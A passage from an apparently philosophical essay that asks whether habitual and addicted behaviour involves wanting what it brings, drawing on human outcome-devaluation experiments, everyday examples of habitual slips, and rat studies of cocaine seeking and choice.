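Combining the tests could tell us more than running them separately. Suppose Hershberger had fed a second set of chicks until they were full, or had made them ill from the food, and then put them in the reversed alley. If they chased the cup as hard as the hungry chicks did, the chase would be a response to the sight of the cup that no longer depended on wanting the food, like the overtrained rat's pressing. If they ignored the cup, the hungry chicks' chase would have depended on wanting the food, even though experience did little to change how they pursued it. Woodruff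 and Starr's finding that chicks peck at a light paired with food, but not at one paired with sand, makes the second outcome more likely.

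## Does a person acting from habit want what the habit brings?

Helen's firm moved across town over the weekend. On Monday morning she sets out for the new building, thinking about a difficult meeting, but pulls into the car park of the old one. That evening her husband, Omar, goes to brush his teeth, as he does every night without deciding to, and finds his brush missing from its cup. He looks behind the taps, remembers last week's trip, takes the brush out of his travel bag and cleans his teeth.

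People would call both of these habits. Helen was rigid about her end, because she kept heading for a place where she no longer had any business, whereas Omar kept his end and found a new means. But Helen was flexible in how she drove. She braked for a cyclist, changed lanes and waited at the lights, as anyone who wants to get somewhere does. And if we take her end to be getting to work, she failed to adjust her route, which makes her rigid about means.

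She may not even have been heading for the old office, but only making a series of familiar turns that happen to end there. Suppose the usual road had been closed. If she had found her way through the side streets to the old car park, we would have to say that the old office was her destination. If the closure had made her realise her mistake, we could say that each junction triggered the usual turn and that she was not pursuing the old office at all.

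Helen, unlike an overtrained rat, can tell us that she didn't want to go there, but she can't tell us why she turned left. One explanation is that driving there was a habit in the psychologists' strict sense, a learned response that a situation triggers and that does not adjust at once when its result loses value. But researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that people have such habits.

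### Training people to press for snacks they don't want

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiments for people. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos corn chips. A pattern on the screen showed which snack was on offer, and a press could earn one about every ten seconds. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everybody then ate one of the snacks until it stopped being pleasant, and went back to the keys, which no longer delivered anything. Those trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were full of, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

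For years this was the only experiment to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to the value of what they are working for. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*) then reported five attempts they had made between 2011 and 2016 to show the same effect. The last two closely copied the original experiment but did not use a scanner.

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
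|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks to the wrists | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
| Pressing pedals to avoid unpleasant noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters took out one earpiece |
| Pressing keys to collect coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms or Fritos (New York) | 64 | One day or three | People ate their fill of one snack |
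| Pressing keys for M&Ms or popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | One day or three | People ate their fill of one snack |

All five experiments failed to show that repetition built a habit. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist by 74% on average and their responses to the other signal by 2%, and the amount of training made no reliable difference. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials seemed less sensitive than people with four. If repetition was building a habit, people with 96 trials should have seemed less sensitive too, but they did not. In New York, the three-day group had pressed 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, yet both groups slowed down for the snack they had just eaten and sped up for the other one.

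The Amsterdam group added a faster test, in which each pattern stayed on the screen for only 0.8 seconds and people were to respond only for the snack they still preferred. In both groups, people responded on average to that snack's pattern 22.5 times out of 27, and to the other snack's pattern 2.6 times. When asked how automatic the pressing had felt, the groups did not differ reliably in their overall scores, but people with three days' training agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Their pressing had apparently become more automatic in one respect but still depended on whether they wanted the snack. Omar's brushing may well be automatic in the same way.

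The timing of an instruction may explain part of the original result. Tricomi's participants learned on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. The one-day group took the test within hours of hearing this, and the three-day group took it two days afterwards. De Wit and colleagues, who repeated the instruction every day, suspect that such procedural details are minor.

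They also caution against reading too much into failures, because the training may have been too short. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, a fivefold increase in training within one session also made no difference, and the researchers suggest that an effect may need several sessions. Helen, by contrast, had driven to the old office for years. Some theorists nonetheless treat the effect of long training as settled. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes it as "repeatedly replicated" in humans as well as animals, which is hard to reconcile with the human evidence.

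### People who keep pressing

Pool and colleagues, working across several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues, using a brain scanner, later also repeated the snack experiment and found no effect of longer training. But when they sorted participants by how much each had adjusted, they found that most people in both training groups had barely changed their pressing after eating their fill. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that one day of training is enough and two more days add nothing.

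Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat what they earned straight away, so they might have planned to save it for later. They might also have thought that a high score would please the experimenter, or pressed because the alternative was to sit and do nothing. In each case they would have had a reason to press that the experimenters had failed to remove.

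To test this, the researchers used money instead of food. In Málaga, 107 students pressed keys for one or three days to collect pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount. They then read that one of the two would now reduce their winnings. Longer training again had no reliable effect on how far people adjusted. Of the students, 71 adjusted strongly, and most of the rest adjusted to some extent. Strong adjustment was more common after three days (40 of 52 people) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what a growing habit should produce. Perhaps the extra practice made the instructions easier to follow.

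The students also rated how pleasant they found each picture after learning of the change. Those who disliked the costly one less tended to change their pressing less, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.20 and 0.28 in the earlier snack data. These correlations support the explanation but leave most of the differences between people unexplained, so they do not show that everyone who kept pressing still wanted the reward. The sorting method is also flawed, because it counted some students who never pressed for the costly picture during the test as insensitive to its value. They had pressed so little beforehand that their pressing could hardly fall.

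Tests that weaken the link between act and reward can mislead in a similar way. Let ΔP be the chance of a reward when one presses minus the chance when one does not. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* points out that pressing still raises the chance of a reward as long as ΔP is above zero, so if pressing has no downside, the best policy is to keep pressing just as often. A person who does this after an experimenter lowers ΔP from 0.6 to 0.3 may look as if they are acting from habit.

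So a person who keeps doing what she used to do may still want what it brings. De Wit and colleagues note that the value test defines habit and goal-directed control by reference to each other, so someone may fail it because a habit is strong or because her control is weak. Either could explain Helen's slip. Years of practice may have made the old route hard to resist, or she may have had a lot on her mind that morning and failed to think of the new address in time.

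### What people do in a hurry

Longer training does affect people when they have to respond quickly. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, described by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people learned which of four responses went with each of four signals, practising for either one session or four days. The experimenters then swapped the responses for two of the signals. People with four days' practice mistakenly gave the old response more often than the others, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

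*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* gives an idea of how long the pull of habit lasts. People had to switch between two sets of learned behaviours, one of which they had practised more. Those with the most training leaned further towards the more practised set when they answered in about half a second to a second, but the difference had largely disappeared by two and a half to three seconds.

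Effects that vanish within three seconds could still matter on a twenty-minute drive, because Helen probably made her mistake at a single junction, in the second or two when she had to choose a lane. She then followed the rest of the old route, and nothing on it reminded her that she should be somewhere else. A wandering mind could have the same effect as a deadline, by keeping her from using what she knew about the move in time. Some earlier studies found that distraction made people's behaviour more habitual, but distracting people during training made no difference in the study of early-life stress.

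Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, examined whether different laboratory tests of habit measure the same thing. They gave the same people six habit tasks in a registered report, meaning that they committed to their questions and methods in advance. In the two tasks they had designed, choosing an option more often made people more likely to stick with it later, even when no choice had earned a reward. But the different kinds of task showed no sign of measuring one common tendency, and none correlated with people's reports of their everyday habits.

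The strict notion of habit now covers only a tendency that practice strengthens and that people can usually override within a few seconds. This is enough to make sense of slips like Helen's. Nobody can reliably train people in the laboratory so that, even with time to think, they keep working for something they no longer want. One recent paper, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, claims such a method in its title and attributes earlier failures to unnatural surroundings and to training packed into a few days. This explanation is plausible and fits the best everyday evidence. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues cite, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room.

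The strict notion doesn't cover everything people call a habit. Omar's brushing is regular and needs no decision, and nothing in the story suggests that he would keep brushing if he stopped caring about his teeth.

### What "did she want to?" can mean

An old colleague sees Helen in the car park and asks whether she wanted to come here. He could be asking any of three questions, and people arguing about habit often confuse them. The first is whether her habit is itself a desire. The second is whether a *standing desire*, one she keeps for a long time whether or not she is thinking about it, lies behind the habit. The third is whether, as she drove, she wanted to end up at the old office.

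Helen does have a standing desire behind her habit, since she wants to keep her job and be at work on time. But she did not want to arrive at the old office that Monday. Her report is evidence of this, and so is her behaviour on arrival, when she swore, didn't go in, and turned the car round. On Friday the same turns had taken her to a building she did want to reach. If she had the same habit on both days but wanted to reach that building only on Friday, the habit can't be the same thing as wanting to reach it.

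Someone might object that on Monday she still wanted to reach the old office a little, against her better judgement. Pineda-Oliva allows for such conflicts, since he thinks people hold incompatible desires all the time, though not incompatible intentions. But then there should be some sign of the desire other than the drive itself, such as her missing her old desk. If there is none, saying that she wanted to reach the old office adds nothing to saying that she made the usual turns.

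It is harder to say what a standing desire is, and when a person has one. Some philosophers contrast standing desires with occurrent ones, which are brief and conscious. Pineda-Oliva rejects the contrast because, on the action-based theory, every desire is a disposition, whether or not anything about it is conscious. He thinks standing desires last because their objects take a long time to achieve. The desire for a long and healthy life, for example, persists because it is never fully satisfied. In his view, someone who loves chocolate has no permanent desire for it. She has a liking that makes her prone to form new desires for chocolate, each of which disappears once she has eaten some.

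Omar fits this account well. He has a standing desire to keep his teeth, which no single brushing satisfies, and each night he also has a desire to brush them, which is satisfied in two minutes. If wanting had to be conscious, then on most nights he would not want to brush, because he is thinking about something else. On the action-based theory, he only needs to be disposed to get his teeth clean, and his search for the brush shows that he is.

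### Habits as too rigid to be desires

Timothy Schroeder has objected that the action-based theory treats habits as desires, because both dispose a person to act. Pineda-Oliva answers that habits, like his boyhood pacing, are too tied to one stimulus to be desires. He reports that many authors, including John Searle, go further and think that habitual actions have no goal at all, so habits do not combine with beliefs about means as desires do.

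This view fits Helen's turn at the junction. Getting into the car on a weekday morning triggered the route, and her belief that the office had moved did not change it. On this view, the turn is no objection to the flexibility criterion, because it did not come from a desire to reach the old office. But the view has difficulty explaining the rest of the drive, since braking for a cyclist and changing lanes are not stereotyped responses to one stimulus. If her habit had a goal specific to the act, as Pineda-Oliva concedes it may, the goal would have to be something like following this road, and she pursued that with some skill.

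Omar's case poses another problem for the view, because his habit does serve a goal. The natural answer is to divide his behaviour into two parts. Being in the bathroom at bedtime triggered his reach for the cup, and his desire to brush guided what he did after he found it empty. Only the reach was a habit in Pineda-Oliva's sense, although in ordinary speech "his habit of brushing his teeth" covers the whole evening routine. This answer is reasonable, but on a normal night, when the brush is in its place, nothing happens that would reveal the difference between the two parts, and we still have to decide what his desire was doing while the habit ran.

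### Leftovers of earlier pursuit

The psychologists Wendy Wood and David Neal regard habits as a product of past pursuit of goals. A person repeats an act in a stable setting because it gets her what she wants, and in time the setting triggers the act directly, without any need for the goal. On this view, Helen once chose that road as the best way to work, and the junction can now trigger the turn even when she doesn't want to go there.

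The view explains why habits so often look purposeful. They repeat acts that once had a purpose, and they go on serving it as long as circumstances stay the same. It also explains why Omar usually gets clean teeth without thinking about it, though not why he looks in the travel bag, since the habit includes no response to an empty cup. Wood and Neal's account allows that his goal can guide him again at that point.

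Participants in a study by Nebe and colleagues grew more inclined towards options that they had often chosen on the experimenters' instructions, with no reward attached. So habits may also grow out of acts that achieve little in themselves. But the participants were earning an hourly wage for following instructions, so their choices still served some goal, even if it had nothing to do with the options themselves.

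This view and Pineda-Oliva's are compatible. One is about where habits come from and the other about what they are.

### Habitual and still goal-driven

Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue that habitual behaviour is still goal-driven, and they reject the idea that habit and goal pursuit are opposed. On their view, practice makes an act quick and effortless, but the act still depends on the person's goals. Omar's case is the easiest for them to explain. The experiments with snacks and money also support their view surprisingly well. Most people who had made thousands of presses slowed down once they stopped wanting the result, and some of those who did not slow down probably still wanted it.

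Helen's case is harder. She knew that her office had moved, so by her own beliefs, driving to the old one would not get her to work. A defender could say that she was still pursuing her goal of getting to work, by a means that had been right until Friday, and compare her to Janet, who walked to a shop that had closed. But Janet's walk was sensible because she did not know about the closure.

Perhaps inattention masked Helen's disposition to act on what she knew. This claim passes the same test as the one about the prisoner's fear of new buttons. Helen can tell us that her mind was on the meeting, and if a passenger had asked where she was going, she would have changed course at once without having to learn anything.

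This shows that she wanted to get to work throughout the drive and was ready to vary her means of doing so, but not that this desire caused the left turn. Suppose that Helen has the day off and is driving to her sister's, and she still turns towards the office, as people sometimes do. She doesn't want to be at work that day, so out-of-date knowledge about how to get there can't explain the turn. A goal theorist would have to find some other goal, such as driving without having to think, which almost any route would satisfy equally well. If people slip towards the office about as often on days off as on working days, their desire to be at work probably doesn't produce the slips, and Wood and Neal have the better account of them.

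### "Out of habit" as a full answer

If asked why she turned left, Helen might say "out of habit". The philosopher Bill Pollard thinks such an answer can explain an action without being shorthand for a hidden belief and desire. It explains the turn by connecting it to a pattern in her past, the hundreds of mornings on which she turned left there.

This seems right for the slip, and better than supposing that Helen wanted to visit an empty building or treating her turn as a mere bodily event like a sneeze. She was driving the car, she could have stopped as soon as she noticed, and we would hold her responsible if she had been late for a patient. So a person can act, fully enough to be blamed for it, without wanting what the act brings about.

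Habit explains only part of Omar's behaviour. It explains why he brushes his teeth at eleven rather than ten, but he looks in his travel bag because he wants his toothbrush. Both explanations can apply to a single act. On a normal night, he reaches for the cup out of habit and also wants what he is reaching for.

### Habits inside larger goals

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare the way habits sustain themselves to a riverbed, which water carves deeper as it flows, so that the bed channels more water. A habit gets stronger each time a person acts on it, and may come to depend on surroundings that she arranges to suit it. But they think a habit on its own resembles a parasite more than a subject with interests. On their view, something like a self arises only when many habits depend on one another. Goals are organised in the same way, with means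 and ends nested inside one another and no single strict ranking.

On their account, behaviour is goal-directed if the agent begins it in relation to some goal, compensates for disturbances or tries other strategies while acting, and ends it in a way that makes sense given the goal. That may mean recognising success and moving on, persisting, or giving up for a good reason.

Omar meets all of them. Helen turns off the engine at her old office, recognises her mistake and sets off again. If her goal had been to reach the old office, she would have succeeded, so her reaction makes more sense if her goal was to get to work.

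Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to an infant mistake called the A-not-B error. A baby finds a toy several times in one hiding place, A, then watches someone hide it in another, B, and reaches for A again. They argue that the baby's search is still goal-directed, and that the error is a failure of coordination among its goals and its practised ways of acting. Helen's slip can be described in almost the same way, as a failure of coordination between her goal for the morning and her habitual way of driving.

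The nested picture makes it easier to say where she was flexible. Keeping the car in its lane was part of following the road, which was part of getting to work, which was part of keeping her job. She adjusted readily at the bottom and top levels but not in the middle, where she had to choose a road. If the drive includes all of these levels, asking whether "the habit" is flexible is too crude.

Their account does less to settle what she wanted. A tendency that keeps itself going may thrive under certain conditions, but the person need not want those conditions, as the comparison with a parasite suggests.

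### A flexible desire and the rigid habit that serves it

Over a year, Helen's desire to be at work leads her to take the train when it snows, get a lift when the car is in the garage and join meetings from home when she has a cold. On other mornings she takes the same road without considering any alternative. Her desire is flexible by any reasonable test, but the habit that serves it is not, at least until something catches her attention.

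A rigid habit therefore doesn't imply a rigid desire behind it. The overtrained rat wanted food, but its pressing didn't depend on that desire. Helen's ordinary drive is similar in that she doesn't need to think about work to turn left. But her desire can usually guide her driving again. A diversion sign or a remark on the radio is enough to prompt this, and laboratory evidence suggests that people often need only a few seconds. So on an ordinary morning she wants to reach the office as she drives, even though habit produces the turns, because she would do something else to get there if she noticed that the turns weren't working.

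A habit can also continue after the desire has gone. A man buys the same newspaper on his way to the station every day, although he stopped reading it a year ago and puts it straight in the recycling. If the kiosk is shut and he walks on to the train without thinking about it, we have no reason to think he wants the paper. If he goes two streets out of his way to another shop, he wants something, perhaps only to have bought the paper.

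Some of the evidence for sorting these cases doesn't depend on flexibility. Helen is dismayed to have arrived, the students in Málaga rated the picture that would cost them money, and the man puts his paper in the recycling. Without such evidence, the sorting might seem too convenient for the flexibility criterion, because a defender could call every flexible act a sign of desire and every rigid one a mere habit. To refute the criterion with a habit, one would need someone who, judging by such signs, wants the result while acting, who knows of other available means, and who still would not use them given unlimited time and attention.

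The man who flicks the dead light switch in his hall looked like a candidate. He wants light, and he knows that the bulb has gone. But he reaches for the switch because he has come through the door, and he has flicked it before what he knows can affect the action. He then feels his way to the kitchen to get a torch from the drawer.

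## Is an addicted person's wanting rigid?

Ray decides on Sunday to give up drinking and pours his whisky down the sink. By Tuesday evening he wants a drink badly. The corner shop has shut early, so he walks to the supermarket, which has stopped selling alcohol for the night. He then asks a neighbour for half a cup of brandy, pretending he needs it for a sauce. The whole time, he thinks he shouldn't be doing this.

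Addiction seems to be an easy counterexample to the flexibility criterion. In 1890 William James repeated a drinker's claim that he would cross the path of a constantly firing cannon to get to a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, wonder whether James made the quotation up, but Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, traces it to Benjamin Rush, an American doctor who published it in 1812. Some drinkers do lose their jobs, families and homes and go on drinking. If wanting can be so strong and so unresponsive to reasons, it is hard to see how flexibility could be part of what wanting is.

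But Ray tried three ways of getting a drink in one evening, although he had resolved to give up drinking. Like the woman who kept finding new ways to look up the opinion polls, he is rigid about his end, but the criterion concerns only means. Whether other addicted people are like Ray is a factual question, and much of the evidence comes from rats that had only one useful thing to press in their cages.

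### Wanting more without liking more

Some people go on wanting a drug they no longer enjoy, and many relapse long after their withdrawal symptoms have ended, so pleasure and withdrawal don't fully explain addiction. In 1993 the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation based on *incentive salience*, the quality that makes things grab our attention and makes us want them. On their theory, the brain's dopamine system gives this quality to rewards and to the sights and sounds that accompany them. Pleasure normally triggers the dopamine, so people come to want what they have enjoyed. Addictive drugs raise dopamine levels directly; cocaine, for example, slows the reabsorption of dopamine. After heavy use, the sight of a syringe or a familiar street corner can set off an intense craving, even in someone who expects no pleasure from the drug.

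To test this idea, experimenters need separate signs of wanting and liking. Holton and Berridge take a rat to want something if it tries to get it. They judge liking by facial expressions such as lip sucking, which go with pleasant tastes in rats, monkeys and human babies. Rats that had lost 98% of the dopamine neurons in two areas of the brain made no effort to get food and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still showed the usual signs of liking when something tasty was put in their mouths.

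Cindy Wyvell's experiment produced extra wanting without extra liking, in four steps.

1. On some days, rats learned to press a lever for sugar.
2. On other days, they heard a noise that announced free sugar.
3. Wyvell then injected a tiny amount of amphetamine, which greatly increases dopamine release, into some rats' brains. The others received an inert substance.
4. The rats could press the lever while the noise went on and off, but no sugar came.

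Without the noise, the two groups pressed equally often. Both pressed more when the noise came on, but the amphetamine group pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than the other rats. The extra pressing stopped when the noise did. The amphetamine rats' faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted sugar.

On a rival theory, dopamine makes an animal overestimate how much it will enjoy a reward, so the animal wants the reward as a means to pleasure. Holton and Berridge reply that a rat that overestimated how much it would enjoy sugar should also have pressed more when the noise was off. A defender of the theory could say that amphetamine raises only the expectations triggered by the noise. But rats without most of their dopamine can still learn that a food has become unpleasant, so dopamine doesn't seem essential for learning what a reward is worth.

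Wyvell also tested rats ten days after their last dose of amphetamine. The noise made them press twice as often as a comparison group, which fits the finding that cues can trigger relapse long after a person has stopped taking a drug.

Unlike Ben, who was trained to press his button whenever a light came on, these rats were never trained to press at the noise. They had learned on separate days that the noise meant sugar and that pressing the lever earned sugar. But the cage had only one lever, so the experiment couldn't show whether a rat that wanted sugar more would also have tried other ways of getting it.

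The results are a problem for pleasure-based theories of desire. If wanting sugar consists in being disposed to take pleasure in it, the rats without dopamine wanted it as much as ever, and amphetamine did not increase the other rats' desire. A defender could accept this and compare the inactive rats to Lauria's Romeo, whose depression stopped him from acting on what he wanted. They would still have to explain what amphetamine increased, if not desire.

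### Between compulsion and choice

Some theorists see addiction as a disease that compels people to take drugs, and others see it as a series of ordinary choices. Holton and Berridge think both are partly right. Most addicted people stop by their mid-thirties, often with little help. Anaesthetists and airline pilots who will lose their jobs if they fail a random drug test are very good at giving up drugs. These people could evidently resist their desires.

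People who have been through withdrawal are much more likely to take the drug than people who never started. If taking drugs were an ordinary choice, they should be the least likely to take it again, because the suffering of withdrawal is over and they know better than anyone what addiction is like.

On Holton and Berridge's account, a craving falls somewhere between a desire and an intention. An ordinary desire, such as a wish to visit the Pyramids, is one consideration a person weighs against others when she decides what to do. A craving leads fairly directly to action unless she stops herself, which takes effort. Her success depends partly on how strong her self-control is, how skilfully she uses it, and how much she wants to quit. She also has less reason to make the effort today if she thinks that one more dose won't hurt or that she is bound to fail eventually.

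Dill and Holton (2014) argue in *The Addict in Us all* that addictive desires are the same kind of thing as ordinary temptations. Many people want more chocolate even when they know it will make them feel sick. By contrast, someone who wants a new gadget usually stops wanting it when every reviewer says it is clunky and badly made. Dill and Holton call the desire for the gadget *cognitive*, because it depends on reasons. They count cravings for both chocolate and cocaine as incentive salience desires, which do not depend on reasons in this way. Cocaine differs from chocolate because it raises dopamine artificially, and so creates a desire out of all proportion to the pleasure it gives. As far as anyone knows, sugar and gambling don't raise dopamine artificially, and Dill is inclined to think a person can be addicted to them, while Holton is inclined to think not.

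Their comparison suggests that Ray's desire isn't rigid in any way that matters to the criterion. It persists even though he believes drink is bad for him. But the belief-involving theory requires only that his actions depend on his beliefs about how to get a drink, and those beliefs change when he finds the shop shut.

Beliefs about getting the drug can affect the craving. Pickard cites a study in which smokers on long and short flights developed cravings only towards the end, when they thought they would soon be able to smoke. Their cravings were about equally strong, although those on the long flights had gone without for much longer.

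Pickard also imagines someone with a severe alcohol addiction about to take the first drink of the day. A trusted bartender warns that the glass contains poison instead of vodka. Pickard predicts that nobody would drink it, however strong the craving, unless they wanted to die. If there were only a one in ten chance that it was poison, or if it were vodka with just enough poison to cause illness, she thinks only some people would drink it. She concludes that we should be sceptical that any desire could be irresistible, because we have grounds for explaining behaviour by desire only if changes in what the person believes or wants could change the behaviour.

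This comes close to the flexibility criterion, but it does less to rule out irresistible desires than Pickard suggests. She grants that the drinker would probably go and find another bar. Someone who always went on to the next bar, whatever the consequences, would respond perfectly to her beliefs about how to get alcohol and still be unable to resist it. The examples with a little poison are more relevant because they concern how much harm people will accept to satisfy the desire, but they are predictions, not results.

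Treatment programmes provide better evidence that addicted people can resist, and that even their goal of taking the drug can be less rigid than it seems. Henden's *Addictive actions* (2013) describes an early trial in which cocaine users earned vouchers for modest goods, such as cinema passes, whenever their urine tests were clean. About 70% stayed off the drug for the first five weeks, compared with fewer than 20% of those who received traditional counselling.

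### Does drug use turn into habit?

Getting hold of an illegal drug usually takes planning and some ingenuity. Pickard therefore thinks habit, in the psychologists' strict sense, is unlikely to explain why people keep taking drugs. But habit is central to a prominent theory by the neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins. On their theory, people first take a drug for what it does for them, then out of habit, and finally under a compulsion that persists despite the harm.

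Studies in rats provide evidence for each stage. BrainFacts' *Science in Progress* describes how Everitt and his collaborators had rats press a lever for long periods to earn cocaine, with cues linked to the drug appearing as they worked. Early on, the rats' pressing was goal-directed. Zapata, Minney and Shippenberg (2010), in *Shift from Goal-Directed to Habitual Cocaine Seeking after Prolonged Experience in Rats*, used outcome devaluation and found that cocaine seeking depended on the drug's value at first but became habitual with long use.

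To study the final stage, researchers test whether rats keep seeking the drug despite punishment. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* reports that rats with only a brief history of taking cocaine all stopped seeking it when half of their attempts, unpredictably, ended in a mild foot shock. In another procedure, 20% of rats kept responding despite shocks after 100 days of taking cocaine, but not after 40 days. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* found that a similar proportion of its rats, 18%, were highly resistant to punishment, while the rest split evenly between intermediate and low resistance.

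A rat may put up with shocks because it wants cocaine very much or because it presses out of habit, and the number of shocks it accepts doesn't show which. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* therefore tested for habit separately and found that it was linked to resistance to punishment. The paper also notes that habits normally give way when punishment follows, so the resistant rats would need to have formed unusually inflexible ones.

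But the usual experiments encourage habits, because the rats repeat the same response. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Are Cocaine-Seeking "Habits" Necessary for the Development of Addiction-Like Behavior in Rats?*, avoided this by making male rats solve a new, harder puzzle each day to get cocaine. The rats still developed symptoms of addiction, according to the Society for Neuroscience's summary of the study, *Realistic Rodent Model of Drug Addiction* (2017). Their drug seeking continued to engage the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in goal-directed behaviour. The researchers did not observe the shift in dopamine signalling to the dorsal striatum that scientists associate with learned behaviour becoming habitual.

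These rats must have been flexible about their means, because a rat that could only repeat Monday's solution would have gone without cocaine on Tuesday. The study is good evidence that addiction doesn't require a fixed way of getting the drug. It doesn't show that animals stay flexible when the same lever works every day, as it does in most rat experiments, and it doesn't rule out every role for habit. Pickard discusses Nathaniel Daw's suggestion that in addiction the choice of goal becomes habitual. On this view, Ray might decide without thinking to get a drink, simply because it is evening, and then think hard about where to find one.

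Evidence from human studies favours the view that addicted people's drug use is goal-directed. Lee Hogarth reviewed experiments that compared people with and without addictions, many of them using outcome devaluation. Pickard reports his conclusion that most of the studies found addicted people no less sensitive than others to the change in the reward's value. In the few exceptions, the addicted participants also knew less about which response earned which reward, so they may have been confused or uninterested rather than acting from habit.

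Researchers can hardly train habits in people in the laboratory at all, so their failure to find stronger habits in addicted people is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that habit explains addiction. But Holton and Berridge have another reason to doubt that habit explains much of it. Habits mostly take over when people are thinking of something else, as when someone reaches for a cigarette without noticing, whereas addicted people are in most danger when they are thinking about the drug.

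Even if habit takes over in some long-term users, they would be no more a counterexample to the flexibility criterion than the overtrained rats. As Pickard points out, the habit theory leaves craving out of its explanation of drug use.

### A cage with one lever and a cage with two

In some early experiments, rats had unlimited access to cocaine. They pressed a lever for it again and again and neglected food and water, and 90% of them died within three weeks. Cocaine suppresses hunger and thirst, and the rats had lived alone for weeks in bare cages, so their behaviour doesn't show that they wanted cocaine more than anything else.

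Serge Ahmed gave rats a second lever, so they could press one for a drug or the other for sweet water. After each choice, both levers disappeared until the next trial. Across a series of studies, 90% of the rats preferred the sweet water and about 10% preferred the drug. Most chose the water even when the drug dose was high, when the water took many more presses, and when they had long been taking more and more of the drug.

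Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats that already lived with other rats choose between a drug and a social reward. Almost all of them preferred the social reward, whichever drug was offered, however large the dose, and however addicted they appeared on a scale adapted from the criteria for diagnosing people. They chose the drug only if the social reward came with a fairly strong shock or after a long delay.

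Delay may explain part of these results, including the 90% figure. Sweet water arrives within seconds, but an injected drug takes tens of seconds to reach its peak, and rats don't like waiting. When experimenters delayed both rewards by about 40 seconds on average, the rats' preference shifted towards the drug.

The minority may also matter more than its size suggests, since most people who try a drug don't become addicted to it. Perry, Westenbroek and Becker (2013), in *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food Identifies Individual Rats*, compared rats that came to prefer cocaine to food pellets with rats that preferred the pellets, and treated the preference for cocaine as a mark of addiction-like behaviour. If they are right, the rats that resemble addicted people are in the minority that still takes the drug. Venniro's results count against this somewhat, because even rats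 with high addiction scores chose company. The proportion that prefers the drug also differs from the 18 or 20% that accept shocks for it, since a rat can accept shocks for cocaine when it has nothing else to do.

A rat with a single cocaine lever is in the same position as the prisoner with one call button. Researchers can find evidence of wanting in how often the rat presses, how hard it will work and what punishment it will accept. They can't learn whether it would prefer something else, because nothing else is on offer, or whether it would find another way to get cocaine.

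Adding a lever for sweet water tests only the rat's preference. The second button in Ada's cell gave her another way to get water, whereas Ahmed's second lever gives the rat something else to want. A rat that chooses sweet water shows that it can forgo cocaine for something better, but it may still want cocaine, just as someone who orders the cake may also want the cheese. As Pickard notes, the rat might even be choosing from habit, because the lever for sweet water has given a better reward in the past.

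To test flexibility about means, an experimenter would have to offer a second route to cocaine and then block the first. Singer's changing puzzles come closer to this test than any of the choice experiments.

### Compulsion as a very stubborn habit

Henden agrees that addictive desires are resistible, but he doesn't conclude that addicted people are merely weak-willed. In his view their actions are compulsive, and an action can be compulsive even though the person is able to refrain from it. He defines an act as compulsive if it meets three conditions:

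- It belongs to a pattern of behaviour that the person regularly performs in characteristic circumstances.
- An inclination, meaning a readiness to act that a cue can set off without any thought, drives the person to do it.
- The person would go on doing it even if she had no desire to do it, wanted not to, judged that she had better reasons not to, and made an effort to stop that would be enough for a normal person with equally strong urges.

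The last condition makes compulsion depend on how much effort someone needs to resist. If Ray failed after trying as hard as most people would need to, he might still succeed by trying harder. This explains why we tend to blame a person addicted to heroin less than someone who experiments with it, although both judge that they shouldn't take it and both could refrain.

Henden considers the objection that drug seeking is too flexible to be a habit, since habits are automatic. He replies that the inclination may have very general content, such as "do drugs now!", which a person can carry out in many ways. Similarly, people with kleptomania can be very adaptable about how they steal. On this account, Ray's inclination fixes the goal of getting a drink but not how he gets it.

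Henden denies that such an inclination is a desire, because he thinks that to desire something one must see it in a favourable light. But on the action-based theory, Ray's state is clearly a desire, because it leads him to try the supermarket when the corner shop is shut, and a neighbour when the supermarket won't serve him. Ray's pattern also differs from the habits that psychologists test for, since Henden allows habits to change with circumstances. What Henden calls a habit seems closer to Daw's habitual choice of goal. If so, it is a form of rigidity about the end, which is compatible with the criterion.

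Henden's later chapter, *Addiction, Compulsion, and Weakness of the Will*, suggests how an end might become so hard to abandon. When addicted people name the colour in which a word is printed, they are slower and make more mistakes if the word relates to their drug. Other people don't show this pattern. Psychologists usually take it to mean that drug-related words capture addicted people's attention. Some think the delay comes from trying to suppress thoughts of the drug, or from craving that slows everything down, but measurements of eye movements support the usual view. If drink keeps catching Ray's attention, he has to decide against it many times a day.

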